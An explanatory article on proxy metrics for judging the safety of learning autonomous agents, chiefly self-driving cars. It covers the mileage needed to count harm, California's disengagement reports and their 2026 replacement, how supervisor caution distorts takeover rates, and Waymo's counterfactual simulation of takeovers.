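# Proxy metrics for the safe operation of learning autonomous agents

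## Why safety is measured by proxies

A safety proxy is an observable quantity that people use to judge a system's safety instead of counting the harm it causes. Developers and regulators of self-driving cars rely on proxies, as do researchers who train robots by trial and error or let language models carry out tasks on a computer. They use proxies because serious harm is usually too rare to count before someone has to decide whether the system may run.

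A test car is driving itself through a city with a trained supervisor behind the wheel when a van pulls out of a side street. The car does not slow as early as the supervisor would like, so the supervisor takes the wheel and brakes. Nobody is hurt, but it is hard for the developers to tell whether the car was about to hit the van, or would have stopped with two metres to spare and the supervisor was being careful. Engineers can review the incident to assess what the car would have done on its own, a practice that Kalra and Paddock describe in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND. This assessment is an estimate, so it is weaker evidence than a record of an actual crash.

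### Harm and the signs that precede it

Harm here means injury, death, damage or loss that actually occurs. Safety has no standard definition, in transport or in general, according to *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2020). *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) collects seven definitions before settling on a vehicle's ability to operate without harm to its passengers or other road users. One of the seven, from the International Organization for Standardization, is based on risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Severity is how bad the outcome of an event was or, if there was an intervention, how bad it would probably have been without it.

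Estimating a probability requires a measure of exposure, the amount of operation over which events are counted, in miles, hours, steps or tasks. Crash counts mean little without it, but the federal order that requires US operators of automated vehicles to report crashes does not require them to report mileage. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues complain about this in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. All of them work for Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which does publish its mileage. Crash risk also differs from one mile to another. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of an automated fleet in San Francisco, which first operated in areas with a crash rate below the county's average. After its commercial launch, the fleet moved into denser districts, and the benchmark crash rate for the places where it drove rose to more than 30% above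 the county's. A fleet's own crash rate could rise after such a move even if the cars drove no worse. A crash rate therefore applies to particular operating conditions, meaning the places, tasks and circumstances in which a developer allows the system to run.

A learning agent is a system that chooses its own actions and changes its behaviour through training, either continuously or in successive updates. A control correction occurs when a human or an automatic safeguard blocks, replaces or alters one of the agent's actions. A takeover is a correction in which a human assumes control, as the supervisor did by grabbing the wheel. Regulators of test vehicles call the resulting end of automated driving a disengagement, and California requires companies to report disengagements.

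Fraade-Blanar and colleagues borrow a distinction from workplace safety between lagging and leading measures. Lagging measures record harm, such as crashes, injuries, deaths and medical bills. Leading measures record behaviour that comes before harm, and all the safety proxies discussed here are leading measures. They expect a leading measure to do more than correlate with harm. Changing the behaviour it records should change how likely or how severe the harm is, and the link should hold across circumstances, so that a measure that predicts crashes at high speed also predicts them at low speed. Both conditions are hard to meet, and a count can seem informative for years before anyone checks whether it meets them.

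### How long it takes to count harm

The case for putting up with proxies is arithmetical. Suppose an agent causes a certain harm with probability r in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it completes n miles without causing any is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, one needs a clean record so long that an agent with rate r would produce it only 5% of the time:

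(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small r the logarithm of 1 − r is about −r, so the required exposure is about 3/r. Conversely, if n miles pass without an event, the upper limit on the rate is 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use the same shortcut, the "rule of 3", for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If 3,000 patients took a drug and none had a seizure, the risk of a seizure could still be as high as one in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, because the limit is the highest rate compatible with the record.

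For driving, r is tiny. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reports in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* that 39,254 people died on American roads in 2024, or 1.19 for every 100 million vehicle miles. Dividing three by that rate gives a requirement of about 250 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 400 million. At the estimated 2025 rate of 1.10, the requirement without a death rises to 273 million miles. Waymo had driven about that far without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, but its public comparison with human drivers still counts deaths together with serious injuries.

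Kalra and Paddock calculated this for a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, using American rates for 2013. They also asked two harder questions, since a perfect record is the easiest case.

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
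| Rate no higher than the human one, given no events at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

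Counting ordinary crashes instead of deaths helps, but this fleet would still need three years to establish a modest improvement in the crash rate. If the fleet's death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, showing it would take 215 billion miles.

A fair objection is that the calculation assumes nobody knows anything about the car except its mileage, when every developer knows more than that. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the realistic question is how much a stretch of driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Good prior evidence can reduce the required mileage. But if that evidence does not come from counted harm, at least part of it will come from simulations, track tests and proxies, whose own connection with harm is then in question. The same contributor defends the simple calculation as a check on optimism,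 because a claim that fails when every mile counts as relevant will certainly fail in reality.

### When the agent changes while the miles accumulate

The formula assumes a single r, but an update to a learning agent may change r, so miles driven before the update may no longer be relevant.

Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet drives 60,000 miles a day. If its developer updates the software every week, each version drives 420,000 miles. A week without a death shows only that the version's death rate is below about 714 per 100 million miles, some 600 times the human rate. By the time the fleet has driven the 250 million miles, the developer has replaced the software about 600 times, so most of the safety record comes from versions no longer in use.

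Participants in a 2019 workshop at the US standards institute NIST saw no basis for assuming that each version is at least as safe as the last, which would let miles driven by earlier versions count as a conservative estimate. *Workshop Report* (Greer, Griffor and Wollman, 2019) describes their worry about deep neural networks, the trained programs that make some of a car's decisions. Engineers typically fix a fault in such a network by adding new training data, but it is unclear what else the data will change. The network may get worse at something it had already passed a test on. The workshop left open how much retesting each update requires.

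Fraade-Blanar and colleagues went through the possible bookkeeping and found something wrong with most of it. If the count restarts at every update, and updates can come daily, it never reaches a useful size. If it restarts only at major updates, somebody has to say what is major. Lines of code are a poor guide, especially with machine learning, and a developer who makes the decision alone has an interest in the answer. Their own suggestion is a weighted running average:

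Aₙ = W·Dₙ + (1 − W)·Aₙ₋₁

Dₙ is the rate in the latest period, Aₙ₋₁ the previous average, and W the weight on recent experience. With monthly periods and W at 0.6, the current month carries 60% of the weight, the month before 24%, and the one before that just under 10%. Older failures count for less and less but never drop out entirely. This is a sensible way to keep a figure current, but it doesn't help when the events being counted are scarce. In a small fleet, the average for deaths would stay at zero for months and then jump, and at neither point could anyone learn much from it about the version now on the road.

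Rates of frequent events can be measured much sooner. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires 96 events, of whatever kind, to estimate a rate to within 20%. If supervisors of the same fleet take over once every 10,000 miles, those 96 events arrive in 16 days. A version that lasts only a week yields 42 of them, enough to estimate its takeover rate to within about 30%. Leading measures are attractive for a system that keeps changing because they can be estimated before each version is replaced. However, counting more takeovers cannot show how they relate to harm.

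### RAND's framework and its four tests

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues wrote their report at the request of Uber's self-driving division, which funded the work and wanted a framework that any company could use. They set aside design standards and engineering processes, which relate to safety only indirectly, and concentrated on how complete vehicles behave, which left four kinds of measure.

The first of the four kinds of measure is infractions, which are breaches of traffic law. The second is roadmanship, a proposed term for something drivers recognise but had never needed to measure: the ability to drive without creating hazards and to respond well to hazards that others create. One possible way to measure roadmanship is to define a safety envelope, a buffer of space or time around the vehicle, and count how often something breaches it and who is at fault. The third kind is disengagements,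 and the fourth is crashes and their consequences, which are the only lagging measure.

Four tests are used to compare measures. A measure is valid to the extent that it correlates with safety. It is reliable if different people measuring the same thing get the same stable, objective number, and feasible if they can get it at reasonable cost and in reasonable time. The last test is whether it is hard to manipulate. For example, a company that rewards its supervisors for not taking the wheel can lower its disengagement count without improving its car. These four tests were condensed from a much longer list with the help of interviews in industry and government, and some sample metrics were then rated.

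| Sample metric | Valid | Reliable | Feasible | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per mile | High | High | Medium | High |
| Crashes above a set level of damage, per hour | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Safety-envelope violations per customer | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Infractions that the vehicle records, per city block | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Disengagements per test-track scenario | Low | Medium | High | Low |

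These ratings are the judgement of Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, and some are debatable. "Medium" seems generous for the feasibility of counting deaths, given the mileage needed; the only difficulty their table notes is that national crash data arrive late. The "high" for the validity of envelope violations was more an expectation than a finding, because in 2018 the car industry had not agreed on what a safety envelope was. Still, the broad pattern is believable: deaths rate well on everything except feasibility, while disengagements, which are easy to collect, rate worst on validity and resistance to manipulation. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues recommend pairing measures to offset each other's weaknesses, for example a metric that is hard to game with one that tracks safety more closely.

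The same four tests apply to every proxy below, including those for robots and language models, which the RAND team did not have in mind. The reliability test is harder to pass when the agent learns, because even an objective count can drift as the agent changes, or as the way people and safeguards monitor it changes too.

RAND's three leading measures also correspond to the three ways a proxy can arise. A supervisor, or software standing in for one, corrects the agent; an instrument measures the agent's margin from harm, such as the seconds left before a collision; or someone finds that the agent broke a rule. The encounter with the van could have produced all three records: a takeover, a short time to collision in the sensor log, and a failure to yield that a reviewer noticed the next day. Often only one appears. A nervous supervisor may take over when there is still plenty of room, and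 a car that runs a stop sign on an empty street breaks the law without coming near anybody.

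## Counting human takeovers

A takeover begins with one person's judgement about the next few seconds. A supervisor who brakes for a van, for example, cannot wait to see whether the car would stop by itself. By the time the public hears of the decision, several people have made further judgements about it, and it has been counted in a rate such as disengagements per 1,000 miles.

Most of the public evidence comes from California. From 2014 until 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their disengagements every year. Claims Journal (2020) called the figures the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, which helps explain why people relied on them so heavily.

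### From the steering wheel to the published rate

When the supervisor brakes or turns the wheel, the car leaves automated mode and its computer logs the takeover. The company then decides whether the event is reportable. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study, found that each company applied its own definition of a reportable event. Waymo, for instance, simulated what the car would have done without the takeover and left out the events in which nothing bad would have happened.

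For a reportable event, the company filled in a form with the date, the vehicle, the type of road and who had ended automated driving: the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. A last field asked for the cause in the company's own words. The DMV published these entries along with each company's test mileage, and anyone could then do the division:

disengagements per 1,000 miles = 1,000 × reported disengagements ÷ autonomous test miles

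Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, listed disengagements for three companies in the last reporting year, which ended in November 2025. Waymo reported 174 in 3,346,709 miles, or 0.05 per 1,000 miles. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported 20 in 1,213,646 miles (0.016 per 1,000), and Nuro, which develops self-driving software, reported 244 in 157,561 miles (1.5 per 1,000). Taken at face value, these rates make Zoox's cars three times as good as Waymo's and more than ninety times as good as Nuro's.

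The disengagement figures do not support comparisons between companies. The California DMV did not require disengagement reports for cars running under commercial permits, so the figures exclude Waymo's driverless taxi service. Zoox reported only 20 events, so even a perfectly defined rate would be uncertain by about 44% in either direction. The department warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, though people compared them every February.

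### Who ends automated driving

Some takeovers happen because the software detects a fault, or detects that it has left its operating conditions, and hands control back. The number of these handovers depends on how well the software detects its own errors, because a car that misreads the van without detecting the mistake won't hand back control. It also depends on a threshold that the developer sets. Google, whose project later became Waymo, told the DMV that it was testing to learn about its software and was not trying to minimise disengagements. Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers* reports that the company therefore had its cars hand over control readily.

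Other takeovers are the supervisor's choice. They can catch errors the software has missed, but depend on the supervisor's eyesight, nerve and instructions. The California DMV's rules make a similar distinction between roles. A test driver must monitor the road and the car continuously, while a "fallback-ready user", the person in the driver's seat of certain commercially deployed cars, need only be receptive, meaning ready to respond when the car signals for help or has evidently failed.

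Khan and colleagues analyzed the 14,778 disengagements that companies reported for 2022 and 2023. Human drivers initiated 86% of them (89% in 2022 and 84% in 2023). Many of these takeovers were precautionary, because employers had told drivers to disengage whenever they had any doubt. The forms had no field for distinguishing precautionary takeovers from necessary ones, so nobody outside the companies can tell how many prevented anything.

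The 86% figure depends heavily on Apple, which filed 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of those for 2023. Earlier data have the same weakness. Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, found that test drivers had initiated 77% of some 39,000 disengagements, mostly from 2019 to 2022, but Toyota, Apple and Mercedes-Benz had supplied three-fifths of the events. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020) found a share of 75% for 2014 to 2018, after excluding about 147,000 of almost 160,000 reports because the two companies that filed them had described every human intervention as "operator takeover". It is safe to conclude that supervisors make most of the decisions to disengage, but the exact share depends on which companies filed the most reports.

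The stated causes are harder still to use. Only 4% of the descriptions that Khan and colleagues read were distinct; the rest repeated stock phrases. When they sorted the causes by driving function, the most common was prediction (24%), where the car had misjudged what another road user was about to do, followed by planning (21%). But planning problems fell from 30% of reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023, too abruptly for better software alone to explain. Companies had joined and left the testing programme in between, and Khan and colleagues also point to changes in where the remaining companies drove and how they described events. In the data of Kohanpour and colleagues, the largest category of cause, at 39%, is "operator takeover", which describes the event rather than its cause.

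### Four influences on one number

A published rate mixes together how often the agent errs, how hard the route is, how readily the supervisor intervenes, and what the company or regulator defines as reportable. A simple model keeps them apart:

R = q(hd + f)

Let d be the number of dangerous situations per 1,000 miles that would end badly without a human, which depends on both the agent and the route. The supervisor catches a share h of them. Precautionary takeovers, which prevent nothing, occur f times per 1,000 miles. The company reports a share q of all takeovers, which gives the reported rate R. The supervisor misses d(1 − h) dangerous situations per 1,000 miles, and R does not include them.

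Suppose two fleets run the same software on the same roads and report every takeover. Each meets 20 dangerous situations in a million miles, but one fleet has cautious supervisors and the other has relaxed ones.

| In a million miles | Cautious supervisors | Relaxed supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 20 | 20 |
| Situations the supervisor catches | 19 | 14 |
| Situations the supervisor misses | 1 | 6 |
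| Precautionary takeovers | 381 | 26 |
| All takeovers | 400 | 40 |
| Published rate per 1,000 miles | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The relaxed fleet has a published rate ten times lower, but six times as many of its dangerous situations go unprevented. The figures 400 and 40 don't show that the two fleets would be equally dangerous without supervisors, with 20 unprevented situations each.

Reporting only necessary takeovers would not fix the measure. Even if reviewers could identify them without error, the cautious fleet would report 19 and the relaxed fleet 14, so the relaxed fleet would still look better. This is because missed dangers never enter the takeover log. To see the difference between these fleets, one has to look for crashes and near misses where no takeover occurred or where it came too late.

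Real companies have changed their rates by larger factors than this by changing what they count. In July 2018 Apple began to flag some disengagements as "important". In a filing quoted by Consumer Watchdog, it defined these as disengagements that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation, and it listed 28 of them in 56,135 miles. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) compares the two rates, which were one important disengagement every 2,005 miles and one of any kind every 1.1 miles. The stricter definition improved the figure by a factor of about 1,800. It may well have been the more sensible definition, but a reader would have learned nothing about the cars by comparing Apple's rate with that of a company that used a different one.

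The rate of takeovers also depends on where the cars drive. Supervisors intervene more in congested cities than on highways, according to Claims Journal, and in 2019 Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while other companies also tested in suburbs and on freeways. The locations of disengagements can also change quickly. Khan and colleagues found that the share on city streets fell from 60% in 2022 to 24% in 2023. A company could improve its rate by driving repeatedly around an empty block, and would worsen it by starting to test in the rain, even if its software needed to learn to handle rain.

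### Pressure on supervisors and companies

Once investors and journalists treat a low rate as a sign of progress, everyone who can influence the rate has a reason to lower it. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora and earlier of Google's self-driving project, told Claims Journal that judging progress by disengagements creates an "odd incentive" for drivers, who feel pressure over whether to engage at a given moment. If he meant that drivers hesitate to switch the automation on in difficult spots, the fleet's automated miles will be easier ones. Hesitating to take over is more dangerous, because it uses up the few seconds in which a takeover could help.

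A company can make its safety drivers wait longer before taking over, without ordering them to, just by reviewing each reportable takeover with the driver who made it and not reviewing uneventful shifts. Braking early for pedestrians adds to the takeover count, while letting the car roll through a red light at an empty junction does not. Better training can also raise the count if it teaches drivers to act sooner.

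Cruise and Waymo also objected to the measure. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief technology officer, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities. Both objections have merit, but both companies also used the numbers when they were flattering. A year before its objection, Waymo (2019) published a chart of its falling rate under the heading *An update on Waymo disengagements in California*. A year after Vogt's objection, Cruise announced that it had averaged one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles in 2020, as The Robot Report noted.

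Companies complained that the disengagement reports were uninformative, but they had written the reports themselves. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous transport, told Claims Journal that some of the complaints seemed disingenuous because the companies were not explaining their disengagements adequately. The rules already required enough detail to show what had triggered each one. Khan and colleagues later found stock phrases in the reports, which supports McPherson's criticism.

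### Trends within one fleet

Vogt proposed reviewing large amounts of raw video instead, and Aurora moved most of its testing into simulation. There is also a case for keeping the count but using it only to track one company's agent over time. If the company keeps its routes, instructions and definition of a takeover constant, f, h and q should stay roughly the same from month to month, and a fall in the rate is evidence that the agent errs less. A doubling of takeovers after an update is also useful information for the developer, even if the absolute level means little.

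Waymo and its predecessor at Google supply the longest series of takeover counts. Government Technology reports the earliest figures, and IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* gives the 2016 totals.

| Period | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2014 | 785 | 1.27 | Government Technology |
| Last quarter of 2015 | 5,318 | 0.19 | Government Technology |
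| 2016 | 5,128 | 0.20 | IEEE Spectrum |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 0.09 | Waymo |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 0.08 | Claims Journal |
| 2025 | 19,234 | 0.05 | Consumer Watchdog |

Waymo's rate of human takeovers fell almost sevenfold in one year and less than fourfold in the next ten. Waymo may have fixed the easy errors first. Or it may have sent its supervised cars to harder places as its driverless cars took over familiar streets, in which case the software improved much more than the rate did. The DMV's forms recorded the type of road, but not what a company had told its supervisors or which events it had left out, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, though Waymo's engineers presumably can.

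As a learning agent improves, its supervisors see fewer errors, trust it more and intervene less, so h and f drift even if the supervisors' instructions stay the same. Suppose that training halves the dangerous situations in the example, from 20 to 10 per million miles, while the cautious supervisors gradually become like the relaxed ones. They now catch 7 dangers, miss 3 and make 26 precautionary takeovers. Total takeovers fall from 400 to 33, but missed dangers rise from 1 to 3. With supervisors this relaxed, dangerous situations would have to fall to a sixth of their original number to bring missed dangers back to 1.

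Laboratory evidence makes such a drift plausible. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Hazards on a road are often easier to notice than objects in a still picture because they move, but errors in a mature self-driving car are much rarer than one in a hundred. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 19,234 miles per reported disengagement amount to about 770 hours, or more than four months of full-time driving. The company does not report every takeover, so its supervisors take over more often than that, but they may still be needed only a few times a year.

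In the best-known failure of supervision, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's supervisor was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for not doing enough to counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The crash shows how bad the result can be when h drops to zero for a few seconds, though one crash cannot establish how attention varies with the rate of corrections.

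A developer can measure this drift. Reviewers can watch a random sample of driving in which nobody took over and count the moments when somebody should have, to estimate the missed share, 1 − h. They can also judge what share of the actual takeovers was precautionary. The developer needs both figures to tell whether takeovers fell because the car improved or because the supervisor stopped paying attention.

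### Why California dropped the measure

The draft rules that the DMV proposed in April 2025 still contained a section on disengagement reports. Companies jointly objected to it, and by December the department agreed with them, according to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The department adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents system failures, vehicle immobilizations and hard braking as the new safety metrics. Companies must also report their test mileage monthly, and they continue to report crashes.

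The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It accepted the industry's argument that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures describe similar situations, in which the automated system stops driving, and that disengagements have the weakest connection with safety because drivers often end automated driving for routine or discretionary reasons. This agrees with what Khan and colleagues found. However, the department describes the old system as one in which companies reported any deactivation, including precautionary ones, when some companies had been leaving some takeovers out of their reports for years. The reports included too many harmless events at some companies and had undisclosed omissions at others.

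### Which takeovers still count

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company to report a takeover if the test driver took control in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The rules define this as a malfunction in the automated system, or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis, including when its performance is degraded or inhibited. For each such takeover, the company must give the time, coordinates and cause in language a non-technical person can follow. This duty begins 120 days after the rules take effect.

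A takeover clearly counts if a sensor fails and the car requests help, or if the car makes no request but the supervisor notices it drifting because its steering has failed. A takeover clearly does not count if it happens because a shift is ending or because the supervisor prefers to drive past a school by hand. The rules also require companies to report every takeover that responds to a system failure, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened, so Waymo can no longer use simulations to exclude some of them.

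The van is a harder case if every component worked as its designers intended, and the software tracked the van correctly but wrongly predicted that it would wait. A broad reading of the definition would count that wrong prediction as a malfunction, and a narrow one would not. The list of causes that companies may choose from includes the actions of other road users, weather and construction, which favours the broad reading. The word "malfunction" and the department's stated wish to exclude conservative safety practices favour the narrow one. In an analysis of the 2021 reports that Khan and colleagues summarise, 69% of disengagements came from functional insufficiencies, such as missed objects and wrong predictions in a system that was otherwise working, and only 14% came from outright faults. On the narrow reading, most of the errors that concern developers would disappear from the public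 count.

The van would probably not appear under the other new measures either. A hard-braking report is due only when the automated system brakes, and here the supervisor braked. The road must also have a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, which rules out many city streets. An immobilization can happen only to a car without a driver. The state's data might not include the encounter at all unless a police officer saw the car fail to yield and wrote a notice.

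### The new measures against the four tests

Disengagements did badly on two of RAND's four tests, validity and resistance to manipulation. The same four tests can be applied to the replacements. The ratings below are judgements based on the wording of the rules, not on data collected under them.

| Measure | Valid | Reliable | Feasible | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after a system failure | Medium | Low | High | Low |
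| Immobilizations of driverless cars | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Hard braking by the automated system | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Counting only takeovers that follow a system failure should improve validity, because it removes the 381 precautionary events that outnumbered the 19 important ones in the example. The count still leaves out the important event that the supervisor missed. Reliability is poor as long as two companies can interpret "malfunction" differently, and someone at the company still has to decide afterwards why the supervisor acted. The company has an interest in that decision, because an application to test without a driver must include the number of system failures in the previous year.

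The change has the benefit of giving supervisors less reason to hesitate before a precautionary takeover, because it no longer counts. They may even have an incentive to brake early, before the car brakes hard and creates a reportable event. Early braking would hide some information about the software, but on a public road it is a much better habit to encourage than hesitation.

An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops and a person has to drive it away, either on the spot or remotely. Immobilizations are easy to verify, and bystanders often film them. They are only loosely related to crashes, because stopping is often the safest thing a car can do when it is uncertain. The report includes a question about cases where stopping is itself dangerous, such as on railway tracks or in the way of an ambulance. A company could reduce the count by making its cars stop less often when uncertain,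 which might increase the risk of a crash.

Hard braking has the most exact definition. The car must lose at least 3 metres per second of speed, about 7 miles per hour, while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Software can extract these events from the vehicle's log without human judgment, so different companies should get the same answer from the same data. The DMV narrowed an earlier version of the threshold because it feared counting benign manoeuvres in which the car responded properly. The same problem limits the measure's validity, because a car that brakes hard for a child in the road has responded correctly. Developers can also tune a car to brake just below the threshold. Whether this makes the car smoother or merely slower to stop depends on how early it detects the hazard.

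For a learning agent, monthly reports are clearly better than annual ones, because a year's total could combine dozens of software versions. But the required fields for system failures, immobilizations and hard braking do not include the software version in use. The DMV can obtain the version by asking a company about a particular incident, but anyone who has only the routine reports can't tell which update, if any, changed the monthly rate.

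## Grading the severity of a correction

Most takeovers prevent nothing, so a developer who wants to learn about danger from them has to grade each one. The simplest way is to go through the logs afterwards. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, did this for a research vehicle running open-source driving software, which needed 30 takeovers in 236 km of mixed traffic. An annotator put each takeover into one of five categories:

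- critical failures, where an accident was highly probable without the takeover
- precautionary takeovers, where the software misbehaved but would probably have recovered
- traffic violations without immediate danger
- deadlocks, where the vehicle had stopped safely but could not find a way to continue
- unnecessary takeovers

Six of the 30 takeovers were unnecessary. Judging by the descriptions of the rest, three kept the vehicle from running a red light and about eight ended a deadlock, so more than half of the 30 involved no immediate danger of a collision.

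Seegert and colleagues concede that this grading is subjective. The annotator's judgment that the software "would probably have recovered" is a prediction that the annotator had no means of testing. Counterfactual simulation is an attempt to compute what would have happened without the correction.

### Replaying a takeover without the supervisor

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo runs these simulations. For the van that pulls out of a side street, the simulation would begin when the supervisor took the wheel. The engineers give the driving software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at that moment, along with the recorded sensor data, and let it drive a simulated car for the next few seconds. For the published results, they used the software version that was in the car at the time. Waymo had used the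 2019 takeovers to improve later versions, so testing a later version on the same takeovers would have made that version look better than it was.

The next step is to check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with another road user. At this stage, the other road users move exactly as they did in reality. If nothing overlaps, the simulation has found no contact that the takeover prevented.

An overlap in the simulation doesn't always mean there would have been a crash, because the other road users were reacting to what the car really did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The supervisor sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the recorded vehicle behind drives through it. A real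 driver would probably have braked. The engineers replace the recorded path with a model of human collision avoidance, which brakes or swerves after a certain response time. Waymo calibrated these models on recorded crashes and near-crashes, and uses different ones for road users such as truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

If the simulation still ends in contact, the engineers grade its severity by what collided, how fast and at what angle. The grades come from ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics. An S0 contact is unlikely to injure anyone. S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse, and S2 means at least a 10% chance of a serious one. S3 means critical injuries are possible.

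### Contacts that never happened

Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with supervisors around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and to 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. They counted every contact, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Since 29 did, there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. This is far higher than the rate Waymo reported in California for the same year, but the Phoenix figure counts every time automated driving ended, including routine cases.

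Twenty contacts actually happened. Simulations indicated that supervisors had prevented another 27, and that two of the actual contacts would have been worse without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted those two as simulated, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

| Severity | Actual | Simulated | Share simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 | 53% |
| S1, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 | 89% |
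| S1, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 3 | 5 | 63% |
| S2 or S3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| All contacts | 18 | 29 | 62% |

Without simulation, Waymo would have counted 20 contacts instead of 47 and graded two of them too leniently. It would have missed an even larger share of the more serious ones, since 13 of the 17 S1 contacts came from simulation. It would also have misjudged where the danger lay. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another driver ran into the back of the Waymo car, usually at low speed. Simulation supplied 14 of the 15 angled collisions, which typically happen at junctions, including the most severe event, in which a driver turned left across the car's path. The actual and simulated contacts differ in this way because a supervisor can often brake for someone who fails to yield but can do little about being hit from behind at a red light.

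Adding actual and simulated contacts also removes a distortion in the takeover count, which depends on how cautious the supervisor is. In the earlier example of cautious and relaxed supervisors, both fleets would total 20 contacts if every missed danger ended in contact and the simulation identified every danger caught. The total would then depend only on the car and its route.

There were no S2 or S3 contacts in 6.1 million miles, but by the rule of 3 this shows only that their rate is likely below about one per two million miles, assuming the simulations are right. Schwall and colleagues say the mileage is too small for conclusions about severe crashes. The results also describe the software of 2019, and Waymo has now driven some 4,000 times as many driverless miles as the 65,000 in the paper.

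### How the other driver would have reacted

At 30 miles per hour a car covers almost seven metres in half a second, so a small change in the assumed response time can determine whether a simulated contact occurs. Waymo's published results come from deterministic models, which produce one response to a given situation, so even if 40% of real drivers would have failed to stop in time, the simulation records either one contact or none. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated contacts might never have happened, and that some takeovers that looked harmless might have prevented a crash with a distracted driver.

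In one case the engineers relied on their own judgement of how the other driver would behave. A car was coming towards the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane late at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a stop, and the engineers assumed that the other driver, who seemed to be impaired or very tired, would carry on without reacting and hit it at 29 miles per hour. This assumption is sensible and rather cautious, but with an ordinary reaction model there might have been seven airbag-level events instead of eight.

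Independent tests of such models are not reassuring. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) examined two models from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, both meant to represent a "competent and careful" driver. The researchers took 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, another car cut in and the volunteer braked to avoid it. The researchers replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's response.

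Regulators use models of a careful driver as a benchmark for automated cars, and Waymo has its own. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) reports that one of two regulatory models braked half a second later than volunteers on average and crashed in three events that the volunteers had survived. The other braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the volunteers. The two models differ by more than a second in braking time, which is enough to change the outcome of many simulated conflicts.

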